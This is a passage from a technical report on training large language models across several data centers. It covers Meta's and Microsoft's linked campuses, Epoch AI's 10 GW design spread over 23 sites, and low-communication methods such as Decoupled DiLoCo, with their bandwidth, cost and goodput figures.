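where E is the number of experts. An expert is one of several alternative sub-networks in a layer, of which a mixture-of-experts model uses only a few for any given token. A conventional, or dense, model has E = 1. Pipeline parallelism sends roughly

2HSm numbers at each handover

where S is the length of the text and m the number of texts in a microbatch, one of the small pieces that make up a batch. The number of experts doesn't appear in the second formula, but the handovers repeat for every microbatch.

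The experimental results were consistent with the formulas. For a dense model of 17 billion parameters and links oversubscribed 16 to 1, splitting the data between clusters was 28% faster than splitting the pipeline. For a 40-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts, splitting the pipeline was 49% faster. These tests used only 64 and 128 GPUs. In simulations of a dense model on 100,000 GPUs, the two layouts differed by at most 6.6%. But many of the largest current models are mixtures of experts, so training one over links with limited capacity may require sending pipeline traffic between sites, which tolerates delay less well than data-parallel traffic.

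Another option is to average the gradients within each building first and send only the result to the other buildings. This made training about 7% faster at 16 to 1, but used extra memory on the GPUs. Meta uses only methods like these, which reduce traffic without changing the training result, so that its researchers don't have to wonder whether the network caused a problem with the model. Letting each site's copy of the model diverge and synchronizing only occasionally reduces traffic further, but carries more risk for the model's quality.

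### What companies have trained this way

Meta has the best-documented record. It trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building and pretrained Llama 4 on more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings. *Inside Prometheus*, the October engineering post by Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026), reports that Meta then trained its Muse models, including Muse Wonder, on the finished first phase of Prometheus. Goodput, the share of a cluster's potential that goes into useful training, was above 85% in pretraining and above 90% in reinforcement learning.

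Those are good results, but they don't show how much goodput is lost by linking buildings, since hardware failures reduce goodput on any large cluster. The Muse Wonder runs had one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours, which would mean one about every 28 minutes for a job on 100,000 GPUs. Data parallelism helps with reliability as well as distance. Meta trains several copies of the model in parallel so that a failure affects only one of them, and keeps 8 of the 72 GPUs in each rack as spares, according to ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026).

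Meta's longer-range clusters are still only planned. In October 2025 a Meta vice president spoke of clusters covering regions hundreds of kilometers apart, according to Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics* (2025). In the same speech, the vice president also described Prometheus as already running in tents, but Epoch AI's timeline shows no Meta tent in operation until the summer of 2026. Li and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that grid constraints were forcing Meta to expand across regions, and treated training at that distance as the next step. Colossus 2 has enough power for several hundred thousand GPUs, whether or not they all work on one job, so Li and colleagues go too far in arguing that no single location can power hundreds of thousands of GPUs working in step.

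Microsoft has announced a much longer link between its Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and near Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. A signal takes at least 11 milliseconds to make the round trip, more than ten times as long as in a 100 km network. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates that the Atlanta campus had 636 MW of IT power in July 2026, and Microsoft plans more than three times as much for Wisconsin.

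Microsoft added the second location because of power and land. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Mark Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer, says that the work had to be spread out and that "nobody's really run into that problem yet" because no one else had reached the same scale. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says the company picked Atlanta for its reliable grid supply, which let it leave out on-site generation and backup power for the GPUs. Being able to train across two states lets a developer choose each site for its electricity.

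Microsoft says its dedicated network has 120,000 miles of fiber, but it doesn't give the capacity between the two campuses, which would show how closely they can work together. It also hasn't named a model that both campuses pretrained together. One Microsoft manager describes a network of sites supporting a single job, but the company also presents the network as a way to move different kinds of work, such as pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation, to wherever chips are free. Much of that work would not require the sites to run in sync. The announcement is good evidence that Microsoft expects to train across regions, but only weak evidence that it has already done so.

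Google, by contrast, has finished models but published little about the network. It trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centers, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025). The distances between the data centers are not public. Google's later Gemini 2.5 used buildings close to one another, so the earlier run may have been regional too. Pretraining across several data centers can therefore produce a leading model, and Russinovich's remark seems true only of much longer distances or larger jobs.

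In a test, NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across sites 1,000 km apart. At 16 bits per parameter, the model's gradient is about 5.4 trillion bits. Sending it once in a quarter of a second takes 22 terabits per second, or about 27 links of 800 gigabits, a small fraction of what Meta installs between regions. Kryś and colleagues note that the United States has a lot of unused "dark" fiber that large companies could use for such links. A rich developer can therefore probably buy enough capacity over 1,000 km, although keeping a frontier model training for months is much harder than running a test.

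### How much power linking saves at each site

Linking campuses reduces the power that any one grid connection has to supply, although the training run still needs the same total. Four campuses the size of Fairwater Atlanta could supply the 2.1 GW run that Epoch AI's trend implies for 2027, and utilities in several states can already serve campuses of that size or smaller. Epoch AI has also described a hypothetical 10 GW run split among 23 sites.

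The buildings of Meta's Prometheus cluster are close enough together to train as one machine with fairly ordinary methods, but they draw on the same local grid and gas supply. Spreading a job over 10 km gets around the limits of a single building or substation but not a regional power shortage, which is probably part of the reason Meta had to build gas plants for its tents. Microsoft's sites in Wisconsin and Georgia depend on different utilities, so local power limits constrain them less, but they need a much longer network and more tolerance for delay.

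Developers also have to pay for the link, including trenches, fiber, deep-buffer switches and the engineers who keep the job running when packets are lost. Most of these costs depend on the distance and the number of sites, so they are a smaller share of the total for a cluster of several hundred megawatts than for a small one. This favors a few large sites over many small ones for pretraining. The same companies are still building very large campuses, such as Microsoft's in Wisconsin and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, which could eventually reach 5 GW.

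## A 10 GW training run across 23 sites: Epoch AI's design

Meta and Microsoft linked data centers that they had already decided to build. In October 2025, Epoch AI extended the idea on paper, with a design for pretraining one model on 10 GW of facility power across 23 sites in the eastern United States, none using more than 800 MW. Epoch AI concluded that the run would take at most about 5% longer than on one campus, and that the network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centers. It published its inputs, so anyone can redo the calculation with different ones.

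### Finding the power and sizing the model

Epoch AI started from federal data on American gas plants of more than 300 MW and used each plant's 2024 output to estimate its average idle capacity. Of the 23 plants on its list, Rock Springs in Maryland had the most idle capacity, 779 MW, because it runs only when demand peaks and generates about 2% of what it could in a year. NRG Rockford II in Illinois had the least, 307 MW. The 23 plants had 10,031 MW idle in total, only 31 MW more than the 10 GW target.

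At 196 kilowatts of facility power per rack, 10 GW runs about 51,000 Nvidia racks, or 3.7 million GPUs. Each rack can do 3.6 × 10^17 operations per second at its peak. Epoch AI assumes that 30% of this goes into useful training, which is typical of past runs, and that the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

51,000 × 3.6 × 10^17 × 0.30 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 4.8 × 10^28 operations

That is about 100 times as many as for Grok 4, the largest training run at the time.

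Two rules of thumb determine the size of the model. Training takes about six operations per token for each active parameter, meaning each parameter the model uses for that token. Recent open models have been trained on up to 480 tokens per active parameter, and Epoch AI assumes 500. A run with N active parameters therefore needs 6 × N × 500N operations, which for this run gives about 4 trillion active parameters and 2,000 trillion tokens of training data. A mixture-of-experts model like DeepSeek-V3 has about 18 times as many parameters in total as it uses for any one token. At that ratio, this model has 72 trillion parameters, and the sites have to exchange a gradient covering all of them.

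Epoch AI chose pure pretraining as the hardest case. A real 10 GW cluster would probably spend much of its time on synthetic data and rollouts, which are easier to spread across sites.

### How often the sites must synchronize

The sites synchronize once per step, so larger batches mean fewer exchanges. But batches can't grow forever. The chips use each batch to estimate which way to adjust the parameters, and once the estimate is good enough, more text barely improves it. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, describe the trade-off as

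D = Dmin × (1 + B/Bcrit)

where D is the number of tokens needed to reach a given quality with batch size B, Dmin is the smallest number that could reach it, and Bcrit is the critical batch size. At the critical size, training needs twice the minimum number of tokens. Beyond it, the developer pays for many more tokens and saves few steps.

The group trained about 400 small models and found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training data:

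Bcrit = 0.0471 × D^0.462

For a training run of 2,000 trillion tokens, the batch size comes to about 552,000 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 1.13 billion tokens, which Epoch AI rounds to 1.1 billion. At 1.1 billion tokens per step, the run takes 1.8 million steps. Finishing in 100 days allows about 4.8 seconds per step, and 5% of that is about 240 milliseconds.

### Adding up the gradients around a ring

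Each site computes a gradient from its share of a batch, and all 23 sites need the combined gradient before they can update the model. The operation that adds up the gradients and gives every site the total is called an all-reduce. Epoch AI connects the sites in a ring so that no single hub has to receive 22 gradients at once, and it cuts each gradient into 23 pieces.

For each piece of the gradient, two running totals travel around the ring in opposite directions. Each site adds its own values to the total it receives and passes it on. The totals meet at a site halfway round, which adds them together and sends the finished sum back both ways. The other pieces travel at the same time with different starting and meeting points, which keeps every link busy. In total, each link carries slightly less than one full gradient in each direction, so adding sites lengthens the ring but hardly changes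 the load on each link.

The signal has to travel half the ring and back, which is 4,800 km in all. At 5 microseconds per kilometer that takes 24 milliseconds, and the switches at the 23 sites add less than one more. The gradient has 72 trillion numbers of 16 bits, or 1.15 petabits, and each link carries 6 petabits per second:

1.15 / 6 seconds + 24 milliseconds ≈ 216 milliseconds

Epoch AI rounds this to 220, which is 4.5% of a step, or four and a half days over the whole run. That is a worst case in which every chip waits for the exchange to finish. The sites could overlap much of the exchange with computation, as Meta does.

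Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but less than Meta says it has installed between two of its regions, so the unusual part of the design is the distance. Even at the smallest site, the roughly 1,530 racks have ports for about 44 petabits per second, more than the 12 that its two links need.

### What the network costs

One pair of fibers can carry 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second, so each link needs about 120 pairs. Burying the cable costs about $53,000 per kilometer and the fiber another $6,700, for a total of roughly $290 million. Each site also needs about 240 switches at a little over $20,000 each, or $120 million across all the sites. The network therefore costs $410 million, compared with about $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the racks.

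The $410 million is probably too low. It doesn't include the transceivers that put each 800-gigabit channel onto the fiber, and the design needs 7,500 of them at each end of its 23 links, or 345,000 in total. At a guessed price of $5,000 each, they would add $1.7 billion. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, puts Microsoft's deals with fiber companies to connect its data centers at more than $10 billion, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Microsoft's network also serves other purposes, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But even $10 billion would be only about 4% of what the buildings and racks cost, so the network would be affordable even if the $410 million estimate were far too low.

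### Changing one assumption at a time

The table shows how the run changes when one input varies and the others stay fixed. The two smaller batches are 63 million tokens, the largest DeepSeek used for V3, and 356 million tokens, which comes from a stricter definition of the critical batch size.

| Change | Computation per step | Synchronization | Time added if nothing overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|
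| None | 4.75 s | 216 ms | 4.5% |
| Batch of 356 million tokens | 1.54 s | 216 ms | 14% |
| Batch of 63 million tokens | 0.27 s | 216 ms | 79% |
| Twice as many parameters, all in extra experts | 4.75 s | 408 ms | 8.6% |
| A tenth of the bandwidth | 4.75 s | 1,944 ms | 41% |
| Twice the length of fiber | 4.75 s | 240 ms | 5.1% |

Doubling the distance hardly matters. Cutting the bandwidth does, but bandwidth is cheap compared with everything else, so a developer would simply buy more.

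A larger model adds less relative synchronization overhead than the table suggests. The table's version has more experts but uses no more parameters per token, so the sites send more data for the same amount of computation. If the active parameters also doubled, each step would take twice as long to compute and synchronization would stay a little over 4% of that time, though the run would last 200 days.

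Better chips are more likely to cause trouble. Epoch AI expects a real 10 GW cluster to use newer hardware than the design does. With four times the computing power in the same 100 days, Epoch AI's own rules would give a model with twice the parameters and twice the training data. Synchronization over the same links would then add about 12% to the training time, so the network would have to grow as the chips improve.

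The conclusion depends most on the assumed batch size, because a smaller batch is the hardest problem to fix by spending more. At 356 million tokens, the developer could bring synchronization back under 5% of each step by raising the bandwidth to about 22 petabits per second, which is within the range Meta reports. At 63 million, the 24 milliseconds of signal travel alone would take up 9% of each step. Below about 110 million tokens, no amount of bandwidth would keep synchronization under 5% on a ring this long. The developer would have to keep computing during the delay, shorten the ring, or use hollow-core fiber, in which light travels about 50% faster.

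### How good is the batch-size estimate?

The largest dataset in Bergsma and colleagues' experiments had 549 billion tokens, and Epoch AI's run has about 3,600 times as many. All the experiments also used the same text collection and optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes), so the law might differ for a frontier model.

Still, some independent evidence supports it. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, also found that the critical size depends on the amount of data and hardly on the size of the model. They define it more strictly, as the batch at which training needs only 1.2 times the minimum tokens, and their law gives 356 million tokens for this run. Under the looser definition that becomes 1.8 billion, so the two laws differ by a factor of only 1.6 after a very large extrapolation. An older result also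 fits: when researchers retrained the language model BERT on 85 billion tokens, raising the batch from 8.4 million to 16.8 million tokens brought no speedup. The law puts the critical size for that run at about 12 million.

Other extrapolations agree much less. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, compares four laws for the optimal batch size, which is the one that gives the best model for a fixed amount of data. At 2,000 trillion tokens, their predictions range from about 45 million to 2.9 billion. The optimal batch is usually smaller than the critical one, so this range doesn't directly contradict the 1.1 billion, but it shows that laws fitted to small runs can give very different predictions at this scale. A newer optimizer called Muon could also help the design, since Schaipp notes evidence that it allows larger batches.

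Epoch AI also makes a small mistake in applying the law, which takes the minimum number of tokens as its input. A run that reads 2,000 trillion tokens at the critical batch size has a minimum of only 1,000 trillion, so the critical batch size is about 820 million. Synchronization then adds about 6%, so the result changes little.

The design may use too large a batch. At the critical size, the run processes about twice the minimum number of tokens it needs, which adds far more time than the 5% lost to the network. The trade-off formula implies that a batch of 356 million tokens would reduce this to about 1.3 times the minimum. Synchronization would take up a larger share of the time, but the run would reach the same quality in about a quarter less time. This assumes that each site could keep its GPUs just as busy on a smaller share of text, which is hard with 3.7 million GPUs in total. A single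 campus of the same size would also have this problem, so distance accounts for only part of the inefficiency of large batches.

### What the calculation leaves out

Epoch AI counts the signal's travel time once per step, which assumes that the sites send many messages at the same time. If they instead exchanged the gradients of a 60-layer model one layer at a time, waiting for each exchange to finish, the 24-millisecond delay would occur 60 times and add about 1.4 seconds, or 30% of a step.

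In *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap*, Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) simulated training with many small exchanges of this kind and got a much worse result. A 175-billion-parameter model on 8,192 H100 GPUs trained about 26 times more slowly with its two halves 1,000 km apart than with them 300 meters apart. They recommend distances of 10 to 100 km. The researchers work for Corning, which makes optical fiber, and their paper favors hollow fiber, but the mechanism is real and matches what Li and colleagues found in simulations at Meta. The result probably doesn't rule out a 4,800 km ring, because the simulated model was about 400 times smaller than Epoch AI's, and the Corning team found that larger models slow down less because each layer takes longer to compute. But a developer couldn't run software written for one campus over longer cables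 without changing it.

Epoch AI also omits network failures other than errors in the fiber itself. It allows for about one corrupted packet per synchronization, which would add a millisecond, but congested switches also drop packets, and links can fail entirely. Ordinary routing protocols can take several seconds to detect a broken link and find another path, according to *ScaleAcross* (Inam, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2026). In Epoch AI's design, that delay would waste a training step or two, which is tolerable if it is rare. A cut cable could take much longer to repair, but the other 22 links would still join all the sites in a line, so training could continue.

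The power available at each site is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates it from the idle capacity of nearby gas plants, but doubts that these particular plants would supply that much to data centers. That capacity is a yearly average, too. A plant like Rock Springs runs when demand for electricity is high, so a data center beside it would have to cut its load then or find another supply. If each site could offer only half as much power, the run would need about 46 sites and perhaps twice as much fiber. The table suggests that training could still work across that many sites, but the developer would have a harder time finding 46 willing utilities.

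### One campus or many

Epoch AI thinks the design would work, but it expects companies to prefer one campus wherever they can get the power. Every long link can break, and saving the model's state, scheduling work and synchronizing the sites all become more complicated. The developer also needs building permits under many different rules, skilled workers and materials in 23 places, and permission to lay cable across state lines.

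A single campus also supports more training methods, since any method that works across distant sites works on one campus too. If researchers found a better method that needed constant heavy communication, the owner of 23 scattered sites couldn't use it across all of them. This is probably the most serious of the objections, because a developer can hire more engineers or wait for permits but can't move the sites closer together.

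The main reason to spread a run across sites is that grids already have spare power in smaller amounts at many locations. Epoch AI cites an estimate that American grids have 76 GW of headroom for data centers that occasionally cut their power use. A distributed run can handle these cuts by giving the affected site a smaller share of the next batch. Utilities also prefer smaller contracts in separate regions, and a developer can expand a network by adding another site, while a single campus eventually runs out of land or transmission capacity.

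Two of Epoch AI's other reasons look weaker now. The 55-month wait it cites for large grid connections very probably applies to power plants, not data centers, and developers have since planned off-grid sites of more than 1 GW.

Its point about grid stability is only partly right for this design. Spreading out a 10 GW load, which is more than some entire states use, would relieve local lines and substations. But all 23 sites would be on the same interconnected eastern grid and would pause at the same moments, about once every five seconds, so they would still need batteries or some other way to smooth out their demand.

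### How the forecast has fared

Epoch AI predicted that developers would build campuses of several gigawatts before turning to distributed training, and would spread runs across sites once they needed more than about 10 GW. By late 2026, developers had instead linked sites first. The largest operating campus, New Carlisle, had only about 1.2 GW, including cooling and losses. Meta and Google had already trained models across linked data centers, and Microsoft had connected campuses in two states.

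*Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to join data centers across regions. *Google scales TPU systems to 1 million chips* (Lin, 2026) reports that Google, at an industry event in September, described linking its own AI chips across several data centers while dealing with limits on power.

The forecast was right that developers still want the biggest campuses they can get. Besides Microsoft's Wisconsin campus, four others should pass 1,500 MW of IT power by 2028, according to Epoch AI's November ranking. No developer has announced a pretraining run across close to 23 sites.

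The five largest planned campuses add up to about 9.1 GW of IT power, more than the 7.4 GW left for IT in Epoch AI's 10 GW design after cooling and losses. They belong to five competing groups of companies, so no single developer could use them all. Still, a developer attempting a 10 GW run would more likely link a handful of gigawatt campuses than two dozen sites beside gas plants. That would require fewer links and permits, but the developer would have to find a gigawatt or more of power in several places, which is the problem the 23-site design was meant to avoid.

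## Training with rare synchronization: Decoupled DiLoCo and tests between distant sites

The 23 sites in Epoch AI's design exchange a full gradient about every five seconds, which requires dedicated fiber carrying petabits per second. If sites exchanged data only once every 24 or 100 steps, ordinary links between data centers might be enough, and a developer could put part of a pretraining run wherever a grid had spare power. The best-known method for training with such infrequent exchanges is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023.

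### How DiLoCo works

Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training text. Each site then trains alone for H steps, updating its copy after every batch as usual. The copies drift apart because they train on different text. After H steps, each site subtracts its starting parameters from its new ones, and the sites average these changes.

The sites could simply add the average change to the old parameters, but DiLoCo treats it as the gradient of one very large step and passes it to a second optimizer, the outer optimizer. This optimizer has momentum, so it keeps moving partly in the direction of earlier rounds. Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, write the rule as

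v_new = w + ηΔ

w_new = v_new + β(v_new − v_old)

where w is a parameter's value at the start of the round, Δ the average change, and v a running value that the optimizer keeps from round to round. They set η to 0.7 and β to 0.9.

Suppose a parameter starts at 10, and the first round moves it to 10.4 at one site and 10.2 at another. The average change is 0.3. Because v_old is also 10 in this round, v_new is 10.21 and w_new is 10.399, slightly above the plain average of 10.3. Both sites start the next round from 10.399.

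A larger H reduces the traffic in proportion. A model with 12 billion parameters takes up 192 gigabits at 16 bits per parameter. If a training step lasts five seconds, sending that much every step takes 38 gigabits per second, even if the chips keep computing during the transfer. With H = 24, the same 192 gigabits cross the link once every two minutes, an average of 1.6 gigabits per second. With H = 100, the average is below 0.4.

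Synchronizing rarely gives the copies of the model more time to drift apart. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the first DiLoCo experiments ran up to 500 local steps between synchronizations with only a small loss of quality. Adding sites reduced quality more. Going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5.

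### Sending the model in pieces

The 1.6 gigabits per second is an average, and the sites send their data in a burst at the end of each round. If the sites in the example computed for two minutes and then sent everything over a 3-gigabit-per-second link, the transfer would take 64 seconds, and the chips would be idle for about a third of the time.

Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 refinement, splits the parameters into fragments and synchronizes them one at a time. With 24 fragments and H = 24, each site sends one fragment of about 8 gigabits after every step, so each part of the model still crosses the link only once in 24 steps. A fragment takes 2.7 seconds to cross the 3-gigabit-per-second link, which fits inside a five-second step, and the chips keep training during the transfer.

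When training and communication overlap, the averaged change arrives after the site has already moved on from the parameters it was based on. Streaming DiLoCo limits the delay to a few steps, and its developers reported a negligible loss of quality for delays of up to five. Delaying the update by a whole round clearly hurts training. *LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) aims to avoid the problem by keeping two versions of the parameters. A site trains one while the averaged change for the other is in transit, and it never applies an average from an earlier round. LACCO gave better results than the other overlapping methods, but it was tested only on models of up to 0.5 billion parameters with up to 16 copies.

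*Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, another successor, lets the copies match only approximately, so a late or lost message degrades the result gradually instead of stalling the whole run.

### Merging without waiting for every site

Streaming DiLoCo still needs all the sites to keep the same pace, so one slow or broken site delays the rest. In April 2026, Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, removed this requirement. They divide the chips into groups called learners, each of which trains its own copy of the model. A separate program, the syncer, runs on ordinary processors and holds the shared copy. It updates one fragment at a time:

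1. Each learner trains without pausing. After every step it tells the syncer how many steps and tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment.
2. When a fragment is due, the syncer waits until at least K learners have reported. K is the minimum quorum, which Google usually set to one.
3. The syncer waits a little longer, for at most about one training step, so that slower learners can take part.
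4. The syncer fetches the fragment from the learners that reported, merges their changes and applies the outer optimizer.
5. The syncer sends the new fragment to all the learners, which overwrite their own versions and carry on.

The syncer skips any learner that is offline or too slow. It weights each remaining learner's changes by the number of tokens that learner processed, multiplied by its tokens per step. If half of a learner's chips fail, it processes half as many tokens per step, so its changes get a quarter of the usual weight. A learner that has been away for a long time copies the current parameters from a healthy one before rejoining.

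The extra wait in the third step made a large difference to model quality. Google trained a small model on eight learners, using two generations of its own chips. The slowest learners ran 18% behind the fastest, with some random variation. When the syncer waited for all eight, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. When it went ahead as soon as one learner reported, the chips were always busy, but the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. With the short extra wait, the chips stayed fully busy and the score was 37.0.

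Merging many learners also required a new way of averaging. The learners' changes point in nearly perpendicular directions, so the plain average of 16 changes of equal length is only about a quarter as long as each one. Google's method averages the lengths and directions separately. With 16 learners, this raised the average score on text tests from 52.7 to 54.5.

### How much work survives hardware failures

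Google's main aim was to keep a very large run going when chips fail, which it measures by goodput, here the share of chip time spent on useful training steps. A cluster's failures become more frequent in proportion to its size:

time between failures = time between failures of one chip / number of chips

Google assumed that each chip fails once a year, so a cluster of 2.4 million chips would have a failure every 13 seconds. The table gives the simulated goodput. The single learner represents the elastic form of ordinary data-parallel training, which can continue with fewer chips after a failure but has to stop briefly to reorganize.

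| Chips | Time between failures | One learner | 8 learners | 16 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 210 s | 88% | 98% | 99% |
| 600,000 | 53 s | 69% | 94% | 96% |
| 2.4 million | 13 s | 40% | 80% | 86% |

Sixteen learners on 2.4 million chips have about the same goodput as one learner on 150,000 chips, because each of the sixteen has 150,000 chips and a failure stops only one of them. Without elasticity, a single learner on all 2.4 million chips would have a goodput of 18%.

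One failure per chip per year is a harsh assumption, and Google calls it arbitrary. Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or one per GPU about every 5.8 years, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*. Meta's figure for its newer Muse Wonder runs implies one about every 5.4 years. At Llama 3's rate, 2.4 million chips would fail about as often as 415,000 chips do in Google's simulation. Elastic training would then have a goodput of roughly 70% to 80%, which is still lower than with 16 learners, but the gap would be much smaller than in the table.

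Google's announcement of *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) compares its 88% goodput with 27% for data-parallel training at 1.2 million chips. This makes the gap look wider because the 27% is for data-parallel training without elasticity. With elasticity, the paper gives 58%.

### Model quality and the run across four regions

Decoupled DiLoCo mostly matched ordinary training in quality. Google compared the two on dense models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters and on mixture-of-experts models with 2.8 and 3.8 billion active parameters. In the comparison that used the most computation, Google trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. The ordinary version averaged 70.1 on text tests and 58.7 on image tests. The Decoupled DiLoCo version, trained with eight learners and simulated failures at the rate for 1.2 million chips, averaged 69.8 and 58.6.

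Results depended on both the number of learners and the length of the run. A 2-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with 16 learners than with eight, mainly on images. With eight learners and 26 billion training tokens, a model of that size scored 54.4 on text, compared with 55.1 for ordinary training. With 1.3 trillion tokens, it scored 64.9, compared with 64.5. Google concludes that the method improves with scale relative to ordinary training.

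These comparisons used a few thousand real chips to simulate the failures of millions. To test the effect of distance, Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four US regions, linked at only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The run was about as fast as the same method inside one data center, and more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization over the same links. Google admits that the comparison with conventional synchronization is contrived, since anyone planning to synchronize at every step would arrange for more bandwidth first. With a suitable network, NVIDIA kept over 96% of its single-site speed in its 1,000 km test on 3,072 GPUs.

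Google's bandwidth figures call for similar caution because they come from simulations. For eight data centers, Douillard gives 0.84 gigabits per second for Decoupled DiLoCo, compared with 198 for data-parallel training. Exchanging each fragment only once in 24 steps accounts for a factor of 24 in this reduction. The rest comes from overlapping the transfers with computation and, very probably, from compressing the changes from 16 bits to 4. Compressing to 4 bits raised the model's prediction error by only 0.09%, while compressing to 2 bits raised it by 32%.

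Google also tested whether a run could use spare chips that are available only part of the time, for example because a site has spare power at night. It started with four learners and repeatedly added and removed more, keeping the total computation the same. Doubling the number of learners when extra chips were available cut the training time to 75% of the original without hurting quality. Ordinary data-parallel training took 102% of the original time, because it had to stop and copy the model to each new group of chips, and its synchronization slowed as more distant sites joined.

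### Two tests with different results

In November 2026 the AI company Core Automation reported training a model of about 32 billion parameters across sites 9,000 miles apart, joined by a 25-gigabit link. A signal takes at least 145 milliseconds to make the round trip, and sending all the parameters once at 16 bits each takes about 20 seconds. The reported results were 0.2525 against 0.2549 bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts data. They differ by about 1%, so the distance seems to have made little difference to quality.

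Palanciyan and colleagues had a much harder time. They wanted to combine computing time that public research centers award separately. In October 2026 they described training a 0.6-billion-parameter model on Snellius in the Netherlands, LUMI in Finland and Frontier in Tennessee. The sites are up to 7,400 km apart, use different chips and have separate job queues.

Training on Snellius alone took 5 hours and 41 minutes and reached a perplexity of 28.2. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Snellius and LUMI together took 19 hours and 48 minutes and reached 37.5, processing 55,000 tokens per second compared with 192,000 for Snellius alone. A run with all three sites reached 34.7. In bits per token, the two-site model was 8.5% worse than the Snellius-only model, and the three-site model was 6% worse.

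Distance caused very little of the lost time. Exchanging parameters and saving the model took about 110 seconds each time, whether the sites had trained for 100 steps or 2,000. A round trip between LUMI and the server that merged the updates took 70 milliseconds, and the model's parameters came to 11 gigabits, so most of the delay must have come from slow transfers, the software and saving files. The delay took up 32% of the time when sites trained for 100 steps between exchanges (H = 100), as in the main runs, and 3.1% at H = 2,000.

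Uneven hardware wasted more time. In one round, the faster site finished 127 seconds early and sat idle for 75% of the training phase. Giving that site more text per step cut its idle share to 8%. Google's asynchronous merging would also help reduce idle time.

The quality gap is harder to explain. The speeds and times imply that the model saw only about 4 billion tokens, and Google found its method weakest on short runs. Palanciyan and colleagues also merged every 100 steps, about a quarter as often as Google. The settings may also have needed more tuning, since raising the learning rate alone improved the centralized model from 28.2 to 24.5.

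The test did show that training can continue as sites come and go. A coordinator lent blocks of text to each site and took them back if the site disappeared. Over almost 24 hours, sites left four times, and the coordinator took back 25 of the 2,070 blocks it had lent, without losing or repeating any. Frontier processed 1,181 blocks, LUMI 649 and Snellius 215, so a fixed equal split would have left Snellius far behind.

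### The energy cost of waiting

Waiting chips still draw power, so Mehboob and Zink write the energy that a site uses in one round as

E = P × (t_compute + 0.30 t_communicate + 0.15 t_idle)

where P is the power it draws while computing and each t is a time. If a site computes for 60 seconds, communicates for 20 and waits for 40, it uses as much energy as 72 seconds of computing, so 17% goes on overhead. With an idle draw of 30%, in the middle of the range Mehboob and Zink give for real GPUs, the overhead would be 23%.

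PowerScale groups nearby sites into clusters. Sites in a cluster merge their updates often and wait for each other, and each cluster sends one combined update over the long-distance network without waiting for other clusters. As training settles down, the clusters exchange updates less often. In a simulation with 100 sites, PowerScale used 3.9 times less energy than having every site report to one central point in every round, and 2.4 times less than an earlier system that chose the best sites but still sent every update to the center. Most of the savings came from less waiting and less long-distance traffic, while the energy for computing changed little.

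PowerScale's savings would be much smaller for a modern language model. Its main experiment trained ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters, but assumed 1.5-gigabyte updates, as if the model were far larger. This made communication large relative to computing. PowerScale also saves energy largely by avoiding waits that Google's design already avoids, since Google's 12-billion-parameter run could complete each exchange during a training step. On a text-prediction task, PowerScale's advantage over the simplest baseline was only 1.65 times.

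### Training over the public internet

Low-communication methods also let volunteers and small companies train a model together without a company data center. Epoch AI calculates that synchronizing DeepSeek-V3 at every training step over a home connection with a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second would have taken about 5,000 years.

Groups have trained smaller models by combining infrequent synchronization with compression. The startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens, using machines that exchanged 8-bit updates after every 100 local steps. The machines computed for about 38 minutes and then synchronized for 7, so they were idle 16% of the time. Epoch AI thinks overlapping the exchanges with computation and compressing them further would allow much larger runs.

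Adding thousands of participants would reduce model quality, however. Extrapolating from the quality loss measured between one and eight sites, Epoch AI estimates that 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computation as one data center to train an equally good model. The real figure could be much lower or higher because the extrapolation is so long.

Avraham and colleagues at the startup Pluralis Research avoid having so many copies of the model by splitting it. For Pluralis-8B, which has 8.6 billion parameters, they used pipeline parallelism with seven stages, and each participant held only one. The intermediate results sent between stages would normally overload a home connection, so the team compressed them by a factor of about 100. Machines holding the same stage occasionally averaged a small part of their parameters in the background.

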